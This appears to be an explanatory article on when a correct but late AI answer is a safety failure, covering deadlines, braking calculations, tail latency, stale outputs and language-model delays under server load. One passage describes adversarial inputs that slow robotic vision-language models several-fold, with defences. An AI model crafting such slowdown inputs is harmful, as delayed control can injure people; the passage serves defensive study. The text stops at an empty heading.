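# When a correct answer that arrives too late counts as an AI safety failure

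## What does it mean for a correct answer to be late?

A correct answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is late when it arrives after the point at which it could have helped. A car's software has to decide to brake while there is still room to stop, a hospital alarm has to sound while treatment can still change the outcome, and a trading program's order has to arrive before the price moves. People usually judge AI systems only by the content of their outputs, such as whether a diagnosis was right or whether the software recognised a pedestrian. That is enough for many uses, such as a translation that takes four seconds instead of two, but not for uses with a deadline.

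Computer scientists studied this problem long before neural networks drove cars, in a field called real-time computing. It covers computers that must respond within set times to events in the physical world, such as those in engines, aircraft and power stations. Stankovic (1988) defined the field and reviewed the most common mistakes about it in *Misconceptions about real-time computing*. In *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?*, Stankovic and Ramamritham (1990) stated the field's central idea, that whether such a system has worked correctly depends on when its results appear as well as what they are. Buttazzo (2011) writes in his textbook *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems* that in critical applications a result produced after its deadline is "not only late but wrong". He has since applied the point to AI, arguing in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems* that in safety-critical systems,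 requirements on timing matter as much as requirements on what the output should be.

### Latency, deadline and time budget

Latency is the time from a stated starting event to the moment the output can be acted on. The starting event must be stated because different choices give different, equally correct latencies for the same machine. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023), a study of delays in self-driving software, measures latency from the hazard itself, such as another car cutting in. Many earlier studies measured it only from when sensor data entered the software. That leaves out the wait for the next sensor reading, which can be up to a tenth of a second for a laser scanner that takes ten readings a second.

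A deadline is the latest moment at which an output can still serve its purpose. It is set by the task, not the computer. Shin and Ramanathan (1994), in *Real-Time Computing*, give the example of an air-defence system that must destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. To do this, the system has to identify the missile within 0.2 seconds, engage an interceptor within 5 seconds of detection, and launch it within another half second, which leaves about 9.5 seconds for the interceptor's flight. Sensing, computing, people and machinery have to share this time budget, which runs from when a hazard arises to when harm becomes unavoidable. If one stage takes longer than planned, the others have less time.

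### A worked example

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, and that it can slow down at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021), a paper on measuring collision risk, uses 7.5 m/s² as the most a car can manage. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which comes to 13.8 metres. To stop in time, the car must start braking within the first 6.2 metres, which it covers in about 0.45 seconds.

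With d for the distance to the obstacle, v for the speed and a for the deceleration, the time budget is

t = (d − v²/2a) / v

*Analysis and Evaluation of Real-time and Safety Characteristics of IEEE 802.11p protocol* (2016) applies the same condition to a driver who gets a radio warning about a pedestrian. The car hits the pedestrian if the distance left after the delays and braking is below zero. In a self-driving car, the 0.45 seconds have to cover reading the sensors, recognizing the obstacle, deciding what to do, and sending the command to the brakes. The table shows one decision, "brake", taking effect at different times.

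| Time before braking starts | Distance covered by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | Stops 2 m short of the obstacle |
| 0.45 s | 6.2 m | Stops at the obstacle |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | Hits it at about 11 km/h |
| 0.6 s | 8.3 m | Hits it at about 20 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | Hits it at about 37 km/h |
| 1.44 s | 20 m | Hits it at 50 km/h |

The same correct decision appears in every row, so a tester who only compared the output with the correct answer would mark all six as successes.

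The deadline depends heavily on speed and road surface. The same car has 1.8 seconds to spare at 30 km/h, but only about a hundredth of a second at 60 km/h. On a wet road, where the 2016 paper assumes a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the car needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It will hit the obstacle however quickly the software responds, and could have avoided it only by going more slowly.

Liu and colleagues found the same dependence by experiment. In four test scenarios, they increased the delay in the control command until the car crashed. With a braking vehicle 10 metres ahead, the car could tolerate a delay of 622 milliseconds at 20 km/h but only 411 at 35 km/h. At 25 km/h, when a hazard emerged from behind an obstruction 3.9 metres away, the limit was 160 milliseconds. *Zhuyi* (2022) uses this kind of physics to calculate a tolerable latency for each nearby road user, allowing for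 the several camera frames that software may need to confirm that an object is there. It then uses these latencies to determine how often each camera's images need processing. Under this approach, one car has several deadlines at once, and they change as the traffic moves.

### What happens when the deadline passes

Designers also have to choose a fallback action, which the system takes if no valid output arrives by the deadline. Stankovic and Ramamritham describe a strict version in which either the main task finishes by its deadline D, or an alternative action takes the system to a safe state by D. If the alternative needs time C, it has to start no later than D − C, which leaves less time for the main task.

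Suppose the car's planning software is comparing braking with swerving, and the fallback is to brake. If the fallback needs 0.05 seconds to take over, the planner has to finish within 0.40 seconds rather than 0.45. This arrangement works because a simple action is much easier to guarantee than a complicated one, but it depends on a safe alternative existing. For tasks that must be completed whatever happens, Stankovic and Ramamritham require a guarantee that covers the whole chain of hardware and software.

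Buttazzo sorts deadlines into three kinds by how bad it is to miss them, as do Shin and Ramanathan. Missing a hard deadline can cause serious harm, as in the control of brakes or aircraft engines. After a firm deadline, the result is worthless but its absence does little damage, as when a video player skips a frame. After a soft deadline, the result loses value gradually, as when text appears slowly on a screen.

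Stankovic and Ramamritham use "hard" differently, for a task that has no value once its deadline has passed, and they object to confusing this with how critical the task is. The braking example supports their objection. The 0.45-second deadline is hard in the sense that missing it can injure someone, but braking at 0.6 seconds is still well worth doing because it removes about 85 per cent of the car's kinetic energy before the impact. If a programmer took "hard" to mean "worthless afterwards" and had the software cancel late commands, the car would crash at 50 km/h instead of 20. Below, "hard" means that missing the deadline can cause harm, whether or not a late answer still has value.

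A time/utility function plots the value of completing an action against the time of completion. The computer scientist Douglas Jensen developed the idea while working on a radar system in the 1970s and published it in 1985 with his students Douglas Locke and Hide Tokuda, according to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*. In *Time/Utility Functions*, Jensen treats the traditional deadline as a special case, with full value up to a certain moment and none after it. He thinks engineers are wrong to assume that any task that misses its deadline has failed and should be stopped. More often, he argues, completing the task late still has some value, which is sometimes negative.

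If an answer's value is drawn as a curve over time, a firm deadline is a drop to zero and a soft one is a downward slope. A hard deadline is a point after which the curve can fall below zero, meaning that a late answer does harm. A flat line means that time does not matter. The curve for the braking decision stays level for 0.45 seconds and then falls, steeply at first, since an extra delay of 50 milliseconds leads to an impact at 11 km/h. By 1.44 seconds the decision has no value, because the car has reached the obstacle. Some curves rise, since a search may give better results the longer it runs. When such a search informs an action with a deadline, the designer has to decide when to accept a good enough answer instead of waiting for a better one.

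### Why "real-time" does not mean "fast"

Engineers call a system real-time if it meets its deadlines, however long they are, though in everyday speech the term means fast. *On the Practicality of Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method*, a paper on repairing electronic circuits, gives the example of a message that has to arrive within six days, for which surface mail and e-mail both qualify as real-time delivery. Buttazzo compares a turtle with a cat. The turtle is far slower, but it copes just as well with events in its own habitat.

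Choosing the schedule that finishes all the work soonest can make a task miss its deadline. Shin and Ramanathan give an example with six tasks and two processors, where one task must finish by time 16 and another by time 31. One schedule completes all six tasks by time 26 but finishes the one due at 16 late. Another takes until 31 and meets both deadlines.

Averages mislead in a similar way. Buttazzo repeats a story from Stankovic's notes about a man who drowned crossing a stream with an average depth of six inches. Safety often depends on the tail latency, the delay in the slowest cases, such as the slowest 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Liu and colleagues cite reports from commercial self-driving cars with an average latency of 164 milliseconds and a tail latency of 740 milliseconds. At 5.6 metres per second, a car with the average latency can avoid an obstacle 5 metres away, but in the slow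 cases the obstacle has to be at least 8.3 metres away. If these latencies are the whole delay before braking in the braking example, the car has plenty of room to stop in the average case but hits the obstacle at about 27 km/h in the slow case.

Rare delays become common when one answer depends on many parts. Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, imagine a server that usually responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second for one in every 100 requests. If a request has to wait for 100 such servers at once, the chance that none of them is slow is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The other 63 per cent of requests take at least a second.

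### Late, missing and stale

A system may fail to give a usable answer by its deadline for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The software may have produced no answer because it crashed or was still computing, so the outcome depends on the fallback action. Or the system may have discarded a correct answer because it arrived late. On the road, this has the same effect as no answer, but the developers' records will contain a correct output, and anyone who counts correct outputs without checking their times will count it as a success.

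Stale outputs need the most care. A stale output was right for the situation it was computed from but is wrong for the situation in which it is used. Suppose that the obstacle is a cyclist crossing from right to left at 5 metres per second, and that the planner outputs a command to steer into a gap on the left. If the command takes effect 0.6 seconds after the image was captured, the cyclist has moved 3 metres and may now be in the gap. If so, the steering command is wrong, and carrying it out could be worse than having no answer and falling back on the brakes. A late command to brake would still have been right, though less useful.

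An output can also be stale without missing a deadline. Liu and colleagues describe this problem in Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. Its software merges what the cameras and laser scanner detect, and its planner takes around 100 milliseconds to process each result. If merged results came at the cameras' full rate of 20 to 30 a second, they would queue up and the planner would always be working on an old picture of the road. Apollo therefore merges only ten times a second, which slows its response to objects that only the cameras can see.

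A wrong clock can do similar damage. According to Buttazzo, a Patriot air-defence system in Saudi Arabia classified an incoming Scud missile as a false alarm in February 1991. Its clock had fallen 343 milliseconds behind after about 100 hours of running, which put the missile's predicted position off by 687 metres.

A program that uses obsolete data is incorrect however fast it runs, as Stankovic, Son and Hansson (1999) point out in *Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases*. Their solution is to store with each measurement how long it remains valid. A reading taken at time T and valid for a period t needs replacing by T + t, after which it is useless or even dangerous. Readings that a program combines must also come from nearly the same moment. A temperature and a pressure from a chemical plant may each be recent enough to use, but taken too far apart to describe any state the plant was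 ever in.

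## When is a late answer a safety failure and not just slow service?

A late answer is a safety failure when outside events set the deadline, missing it can cause harm, and no safe fallback action takes over. If any of these conditions isn't met, the delay may annoy people or cost them money, but it is only slow service. Whether anyone could have foreseen the delay also matters, mainly for working out who should have prevented it.

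Whether a late answer is a safety failure depends largely on what counts as harm. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, define harm as injury, ill health, or damage to property or the environment. They define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. They consider a system safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate, so a safe system can still fail sometimes.

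### How safety engineers classify lateness

Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues say in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) that a system fails when it stops doing what it is for. They separate content failures, in which the information is wrong, from timing failures, in which it arrives too early or too late. If the output stops altogether, as when planning software crashes, they call it a halt failure.

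They judge failure by the system's purpose, even where the written specification differs. Suppose the car in the braking example must start braking within 0.45 seconds to avoid the obstacle, but the specification allows 0.5. Software that takes 0.48 seconds meets the specification, but the car hits the obstacle at about 9 km/h. By their definitions, the system has failed and the fault is in the specification.

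Avizienis and colleagues grade the consequences of a failure separately from its type. In a minor failure, the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, while in a catastrophic failure it is orders of magnitude larger. They define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Under this definition, a timing failure is a safety failure only if its consequences are catastrophic.

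Engineers use hazard analysis to look for dangerous delays before they build a machine. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), explained in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts list the commands a controller can give and look for circumstances in which each could lead to a hazard. Giving a command can be unsafe, and so can failing to give it, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon. In the handbook's example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, one unsafe action is a brake command that comes too late after touchdown to slow the aircraft enough. The entry gives the limit as "TBD" (to be determined) seconds. Analysts can use STPA to identify that a command has a deadline, but they need another source for the number.

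For cars, it can come from the fault-tolerant time interval in ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. The standard defines this as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, according to Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*. Within that time the car must detect the fault and reach a safe state, a condition that *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives as

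detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

If a steering fault could become dangerous after 200 milliseconds and the car needs 120 to notice it, a backup that takes 100 to engage is too slow. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applies the same limit to a self-driving system with a backup, requiring every step of the switch-over to finish before the fault could become dangerous.

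Engineers still have to decide when the hazardous event begins, and Jones and colleagues say current practice relies on subjective judgement. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. The interval ends when the score passes a threshold. This makes the measurement repeatable, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

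Chemical plants use a similar interval, the process safety time, but its definitions differ on where it ends. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, ends it with the hazardous event. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a definition from the industrial standard IEC 61508 that ends it at the deadline for completing the preventive action. Suppose a reactor will burst 10 minutes after its cooling pump fails, and backup cooling needs 3 minutes to take effect. The backup has to be running by minute 7, so a correct warning in minute 8 would come too late to prevent the burst. A member of the committee for a related standard said on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that people often misuse the term, and that the committee was drafting a new one, "maximum equipment response time".

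Both intervals start with a fault or failure, so they fit AI poorly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, and a driving model that always takes a second to respond is not malfunctioning. The National Academies describe another standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. For such a system, the interval has to start with the hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

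### A test in four questions

These methods suggest four questions to ask about any late answer:

1. Does the deadline come from the world or from a service target?
2. Does harm follow from a miss?
3. Is the fallback action safe?
4. Was the lateness foreseeable?

A company that promises to answer chat messages within three seconds can change the promise to five, and this affects only customers' patience. The 0.45-second limit in the braking example is physical, so nobody can extend it. Many engineering deadlines fall between these two, and they count as physical if an engineer can trace them back to a physical deadline. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a test in which AI models watch video and warn of danger, treats 0.3 seconds as the limit for each call to a model, because the next stretch of video is due by then. Passing that limit doesn't itself cause an accident, but a model that falls a little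 further behind with each stretch will eventually warn too late about a real one.

The question about harm is what a miss can cause in the conditions where people use the system. A car that brakes too late at an empty crossing has failed in the same way as one that hits somebody. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* explains that this industrial standard uses "hazardous event" for an event that can cause harm and "harmful event" for one that has. The frequency of misses also matters, because some controllers tolerate an occasional one. Analysts also need to decide beforehand what they count as harm. Leveson and Thomas let them include losses of performance, which could make even a slow chatbot "unsafe". The National Academies' narrower definition avoids this.

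*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that whether a missed deadline matters depends on what the system does with a late result. In the laboratory simulations of *Late but Valuable* (2026), a language model decides what to do with a sample, and if its answer is late, the system falls back on rejecting the sample, which is cautious but may waste a good one. An answer that agrees with the fallback adds nothing, however fast it arrives. A car that keeps following its last command has a much worse fallback, because that command soon becomes outdated.

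Developers can also try to meet a deadline by letting the system skip verification. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) counts this as a failure, even though the answer arrives on time.

Whether a late answer is a safety failure does not depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the delay. Avizienis and colleagues accept that people may recognise a failure only by its consequences, and a delay that surprises the engineers can injure a pedestrian as badly as one they expected. Foreseeability does help to show who should have acted, and developers can measure most lateness in advance. In *PaSBench-Video*, the tail latency, taken at the slowest 5 per cent of calls, was typically two to five times the median. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, lists ordinary causes of delay, such as overheated chips, and warning signs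 that operators can monitor, such as the age of the commands a machine is carrying out.

Knowing about a hazard is often not enough to prevent a disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that before disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people knew of the risks but their organisations did not act on them.

### Three invented cases

A shop's chatbot takes 20 seconds to answer a question about returns, when the company's target is three. The car from the braking example receives its brake command after 0.6 seconds and hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h. Its developers had seen delays that long in testing but provided no fallback. In the chemical plant, an operator notices the rising temperature and turns on the backup cooling in minute 4, and the AI monitor warns of overheating in minute 8.

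| Question | Chatbot | Brake command | Reactor warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the deadline come from? | Company target | The world: 0.45 seconds | The world: backup cooling on by minute 7 |
| Does harm follow from a miss? | No | Yes, a collision | It could, if nobody else acts |
| Is the fallback safe? | Yes, the customer waits | No, the car drives on | Only if the plant relied on the operator by design |
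| Was the lateness foreseeable? | Yes | Yes, from testing | Yes, if anyone had timed the monitor |
| Result | Slow service | Safety failure | Depends on the operator's role |

Whether the chatbot's delay is a safety failure depends on what people ask it. If a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed drain cleaner, the child's injury, rather than the company, determines how long the parent can safely wait, and the same 20-second delay uses up some of that time.

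The reactor warning is the hardest case. It was a timing failure, because it came too late to be useful, but it did no harm. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish between redundancy that designers add to stop errors from causing failures and redundancy that happens to have the same effect. If the plant's procedures had the operator check the temperature every few minutes, she was the planned fallback and it worked, so the late warning was a defect in one of two protections. If she happened to be walking past, the plant was lucky, and its managers should treat the event as a safety failure even though nobody was hurt, because the room may be empty the next time a warning is late. Leveson and Thomas would list the late warning as an unsafe action either way, since STPA assumes the worst case, in which safeguards may not work.

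### Did the model fail, or the system?

A company that supplies AI models could object to the verdict on the brake command. Its model recognised the obstacle and chose the right action. The integrator, the company that built the model into the car, chose its computer and its deadline. More training would not have helped, either. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a latency gap "belongs to the loop, not the weights", the weights being the numbers a model learns in training. According to the paper, a model can learn to predict what will happen during a fixed delay, but it still has to act on old observations, so training cannot lower the smallest risk it could achieve. Calling the late brake command an AI safety failure would send engineers to repair the wrong part. And if every delay were a safety failure, the term would no longer distinguish the dangerous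 ones.

The supplier is right about the repair, but a safety failure still took place. Kroll and colleagues draw on a long tradition in safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The car may hit the obstacle even if the camera, the model and the brakes all do what their makers promised, and a model's benchmark score describes only one of those components.

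Experiments by Huang and colleagues support this. In simulation, they gave SimLingo, a leading driving model, a deadline shorter than its latency, and it collided on 80 to 90 per cent of routes. On a full-scale vehicle, their latency limit ruled out the two models with the highest benchmark scores, and neither completed a trip when driving the vehicle. The model they selected passed on four of five trips. This was a small trial on one vehicle, but the selection method is useful more widely. They measure the time from camera image to finished plan on the vehicle's own computer and reject any model that exceeds the limit, whatever its benchmark score.

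A calculation in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* shows why timing the model alone is not enough. Suppose a system normally takes time T, and one component accounts for a fraction f of it. If that component becomes A times slower, the system misses a deadline D only if

(1 + f(A − 1)) × T > D

Suppose a system takes 100 milliseconds to answer, 30 of them for the model, and has a deadline of 200 milliseconds. If the model becomes three times slower, the total rises to 160 milliseconds and the system still meets its deadline. If the model becomes five times slower, the total rises to 220 milliseconds and the system misses it. With a deadline of 150 milliseconds, the system would miss it even with the smaller slowdown.

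The integrator only partly chose the deadline. It chose the computer and perhaps the car's top speed, but the deadline then followed from physics. The integrator also doesn't always control the model's speed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that suppliers may update a model outside the system owner's control. An update that slowed the model could make it exceed a time budget that was adequate when the owner tested it.

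The four questions address the worry that the term is empty, since they exclude the many delays that only break a service target or that a safe fallback covers. Answering them does not settle which company is at fault. A similar dispute arose over misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer nobody can misuse. O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its use. O'Keefe's answer suits lateness better. If a supplier guarantees a response within 200 milliseconds on stated hardware and the model takes 400, both the model and the car have failed. If the supplier made no such promise, the integrator should have measured the delay before relying on the model.

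### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "AI safety" itself. Many people use it for the danger that a misaligned AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend, perhaps by deceiving them or resisting their control. The National Academies limit "safety" to physical harm to people or property, which they describe as a subset of broader, less well-defined AI safety concerns that include privacy and fairness. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop had no single concise definition, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025).

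A late brake command is a safety failure in the engineering sense, even if the model has exactly the goals its developers wanted. A deceptive model may still answer on time, so testing for one problem is little help in finding the other. Someone who looks for deception studies what the model does and why, and may never time it on the computer that will run it.

Detecting dangerous delays requires assessing the whole system where people use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such assessments as part of AI safety but notes that audits of this kind are not yet common.

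## Why do AI systems miss deadlines?

AI systems miss deadlines because an answer passes through several stages before anyone can act on it, and the time each stage takes varies between requests. In language models, the computing stage varies most because some answers are much longer than others. Other programs on the same hardware can also slow a model down, even when its input stays the same.

### From event to action

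Delay begins before the model receives any data, because a sensor must first take a reading and pass it to the computer. *Wire-Level Interrupt-to-Decision Latency of On-Sensor MLC versus Host Inference* (2026), a study of motion sensors with built-in machine learning, notes that independent measurements rarely show how much of the delay comes from reading the sensor.

Software then has to turn the reading into a request, which can take longer than the model takes to answer. In *Late but Valuable*, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 had 2.1 seconds to accept or reject a simulated laboratory sample. When it answered without reasoning first, 98.8 per cent of its answers arrived within 2.1 seconds of the request being sent. But at least 96.5 per cent were late when timed from the measurement, because preparing the requests and spacing them out took a median of 4.6 seconds. Another laboratory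 might space its requests more closely, but it would not detect this kind of delay if it started timing only when it sent the request.

If the model runs in a data centre, the request also crosses a network and may wait behind other customers' requests. In a further check of 300 decisions, Haiku's median response time without reasoning was 1.00 second, but the slowest 1% took over four seconds. A customer who sees only the total time can't tell whether the network, the queue or the model caused the delay.

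Queues also form inside a single machine. Buttazzo says that AI software usually runs each model to the end without interruption. If a car's computer has just started analysing a distant parked van when a pedestrian steps out, it can't analyse the pedestrian until it has finished with the van. Real-time engineers call this priority inversion. One remedy he describes is to split the neural network into stages, so that urgent work can take over between them.

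Finally, checking the answer may add delay. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) describes one approach for safety-critical uses, in which several different networks process the same input and vote. A vote that needs every network has to wait for the slowest, and networks that share a chip may slow each other down.

### Why engineers can set a limit for a fixed program

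For brakes and aircraft controls, engineers try to establish the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on particular hardware. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) explains that no method can do this for every program, because it would also have to determine whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. Real-time programmers therefore write restricted programs, in which every loop has a maximum number of repetitions. An analysis tool can then cover all the paths through the program and calculate a time that none of them exceeds.

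Timing a program in tests is easier than calculating its longest possible running time, but the slowest run in a test is usually faster than the slowest possible run. A calculated limit is usually too high, which wastes some computing power but is safe. The calculation is difficult on modern processors, where the same instruction can take several orders of magnitude longer depending on what ran before it. On one Motorola chip, a delay in fetching an instruction could make the program finish sooner, so analysts can't find the slowest run by assuming the slowest case at each step.

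A neural network of fixed size suits this method well, because it performs much the same calculations on every input. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) guaranteed that the controller of a model race car would finish within 82.83 milliseconds, ahead of its 100-millisecond deadline. The guarantee required simpler arithmetic, because the time ordinary decimal calculations take was too hard to predict.

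Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, apply the method to image-recognition networks for aircraft. They calculate a limit for each layer and add the limits up. For one network the total was 29 billion processor cycles, over half of them in a single layer. Dividing the work among four processor cores lowered the limit by only 8 per cent, and the cores then competed for memory. They allow for this competition with a safety margin instead of analysing it. When they timed the code on a real chip, one layer took far longer than usual in one run out of ten, which a shorter test could easily have missed.

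Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), where tight limits on running time are harder to calculate. According to *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026), analysts can't see how a GPU carries out its work, so they have to make more pessimistic assumptions. *DARIS* (2025) explains that sharing the GPU among several networks makes the estimates even more pessimistic. Running one network at a time makes the timing predictable, but the GPU gets less work done.

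### Why a language model is harder to time

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, until it produces a special token that ends the answer. Nobody knows in advance how many tokens this will take. Developers can cap the number, which in principle restores a worst-case time limit, but that limit is often too high to be useful. In the experiment below, Qwen3-8B had a cap of 8,192 tokens when it reasoned before answering. At 36 tokens a second, its average answer of about 1,360 tokens took 38 seconds, but an answer that reached the cap would have taken nearly four minutes. A lower cap may cut the model off before it reaches a conclusion.

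Some developers rely on measurements instead. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) ran three sizes of the Llama 3 language model 300 times each and used each model's slowest run as its deadline. The deadlines were 186 milliseconds for the smallest model, 250 for the middle one and 613 for the largest. Because these maximums were measured rather than proven, a later run could take longer. If conditions stay the same, the next run has a 1 in 301 chance of being slower than all 300 before it. A coach that consulted the model every second would miss its deadline about once every five minutes.

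Conditions may also change while a system is answering. On an embedded chip tested in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026), the time per token rose by less than 3 per cent over a 2,000-token answer. The deadline was so tight that this increase raised the miss rate from 0.83 to 9.9 per cent.

*Late but Valuable* gives a rough rule for whether an answer will arrive in time. If the first token appears after a delay t₀ and the model then generates r tokens per second, an answer of n tokens meets a deadline s only if

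n ≤ r(s − t₀)

The bracket is the time left after the first token appears, and multiplying it by the speed gives the number of tokens that fit in that time. All times must be measured from the same event, and any time needed to check the answer or act on it must be subtracted from s. In the 0.45 seconds of the braking example, a model generating 36 tokens a second could produce only 16 tokens, even if the first appeared immediately and the brakes needed no time.

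### How a busy server makes answers late

Both t₀ and r depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *Late but Valuable* measured this with Qwen3-8B, a freely available language model, running on one GPU. Requests arrived simultaneously in bursts of 8 or 56. Six requests in each burst counted towards the results, and the rest were there to load the server. Each asked the model to accept or reject a simulated laboratory sample, and answers that took 45 seconds or more were too late to use.

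When the model reasoned before answering, 79.2 per cent of its answers were valid and on time with 8 requests, but only 1.4 per cent with 56. That is a fall from 57 answers out of 72 to just one. Over the same change, the server's total output tripled, from 140 to 438 tokens a second. An operator who watched only total output would have thought the server was doing better. The average answer took 48 seconds longer:

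| Stage | 8 requests | 56 requests | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending the request | 0.13 s | 0.71 s | 0.6 s |
| From sending to the first token | 1.95 s | 9.33 s | 7.4 s |
| Generating the answer | 37.29 s | 77.37 s | 40.1 s |
| Total | 39.37 s | 87.41 s | 48.0 s |

Most of the added time came from slower generation. The server worked on many answers at once, so each one progressed at about half the speed, 17.4 tokens a second instead of 35.8. Queueing explains only a small part of the increase. Across all the requests in a burst, the average wait before the server started work rose from 0.1 to 5.8 seconds. Longer answers added 1.7 seconds.

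With these averages, the rule gives a limit of about 1,540 tokens per answer for bursts of 8 requests and 610 for bursts of 56. The median answer in the larger bursts had about 1,260 tokens. Applied to the length of each answer, the rule predicts that 11 per cent of answers in the larger bursts would arrive in time. Far fewer did, because some started later or ran more slowly than average. A designer who relied on average speeds would therefore have expected too many answers to meet the deadline.

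Answers without reasoning were only seven tokens long, and all of them met the deadline under both loads. Their average time still rose from 2.6 to 14.2 seconds, mostly because the first token took longer to arrive, so some of them would have missed a ten-second deadline.

The bursts were deliberately harsh. In an earlier test with more natural timing and no reasoning, 56 simulated laboratories did not fully load the same GPU. The figures come from one model on one GPU, so other servers will slow down by different amounts. But bursts are likely wherever a single event, such as a power dip, makes many machines send requests at once.

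### Competition for a shared chip

A model that runs on the device avoids delays caused by the internet connection and other customers, but it still shares the chip with the device's other software. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, tested an image-recognition model with a deadline of 100 milliseconds on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer. On the main processor with nothing else running, the model took 14.5 milliseconds on average and 18.6 in the slowest 1 per cent of cases. When other programs were using the processor, memory, disk and wireless links, the average rose to 104 milliseconds and the slowest 1 per cent took at least 165.1. The model's outputs did not change, so an accuracy test would not have detected the delays.

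A much lighter load also caused misses. With the processor a quarter loaded, the average time was 33.4 milliseconds, well within the deadline, but the slowest 1 per cent took more than 111 milliseconds.

A version of the network running on the same computer's GPU stayed below 11 milliseconds throughout. That version also used different software and less precise arithmetic, so Swami cautions that the difference can't be attributed to the separate hardware alone. The deadline was a representative figure, not one from a particular medical device.

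An AI model can also make other programs miss their deadlines. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) considers a home robot that uses a language model to plan and chat while other software watches for obstacles. On a desktop computer whose processor and GPU share one memory, the language model made the robot's perception and control tasks take 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. Generating one token kept the GPU busy for about 70 milliseconds, while some of those tasks had deadlines of 45 milliseconds. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the language model did not slow these tasks. A robot could therefore hit someone because its language model delayed the software that watches for obstacles, even if nobody was waiting for the model's answer.

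Giving the language model a smaller share of the GPU barely helped, because memory was the bottleneck. Zhang and Ma instead pause the model between layers whenever an urgent task might miss its deadline, which kept misses within their 2 per cent target. Dividing the GPU works better when the competing programs are neural networks both running on it. Martín and colleagues found that this separated the networks almost completely on a larger embedded computer. On the Jetson Orin Nano, however, running two networks together pushed power draw close to the board's maximum. At times the GPU's clock speed suddenly fell to about half its maximum, and the network whose timing the team was tracking missed deadlines.

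### Inputs that make a model slow

Some AI systems tend to be slowest when the situation is most complicated, even if no one intends it. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (2025) describes research showing that language models give longer answers, and so take more time, when the input is uncertain. In *Late but Valuable*, the median response time of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 1.3 seconds on easy decisions to 10.2 seconds on hard ones. Software that detects objects in images often has to sort through many overlapping candidates, so a crowded crossing can take longer to process than an empty road.

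An attacker can exploit the same weakness by crafting inputs that create extra work. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) tested this on models that interpret images and text for robots, and in the strongest case the model took almost seven times as long to respond. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* warns that such an attack may leave the answer unchanged, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may miss it.

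It is less clear how practical these attacks are. In an independent evaluation described in the same survey, four attacks on object detectors did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the model, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model a car was using.

The survey's main suggested defence is a work budget, which limits how much work can enter a slow stage, for example by capping the number of candidate objects. The limit must apply before that stage, because cutting the results afterwards saves no time. A budget also helps with inputs that happen to take a long time to process, but if it is too tight, the software may discard a real pedestrian in a crowded street.

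## What happens when a controller's model is slower than the machine it runs?

The machine keeps moving while the model computes, so each correction fits a situation that has already passed. A short delay only makes the machine less precise. A longer one can make the corrections push in the wrong direction, until the machine shakes, drifts or falls over. Engineers have several ways to keep a slow model out of urgent work, but most depend on the machine having something safe to do while it waits.

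### Why delay makes feedback unstable

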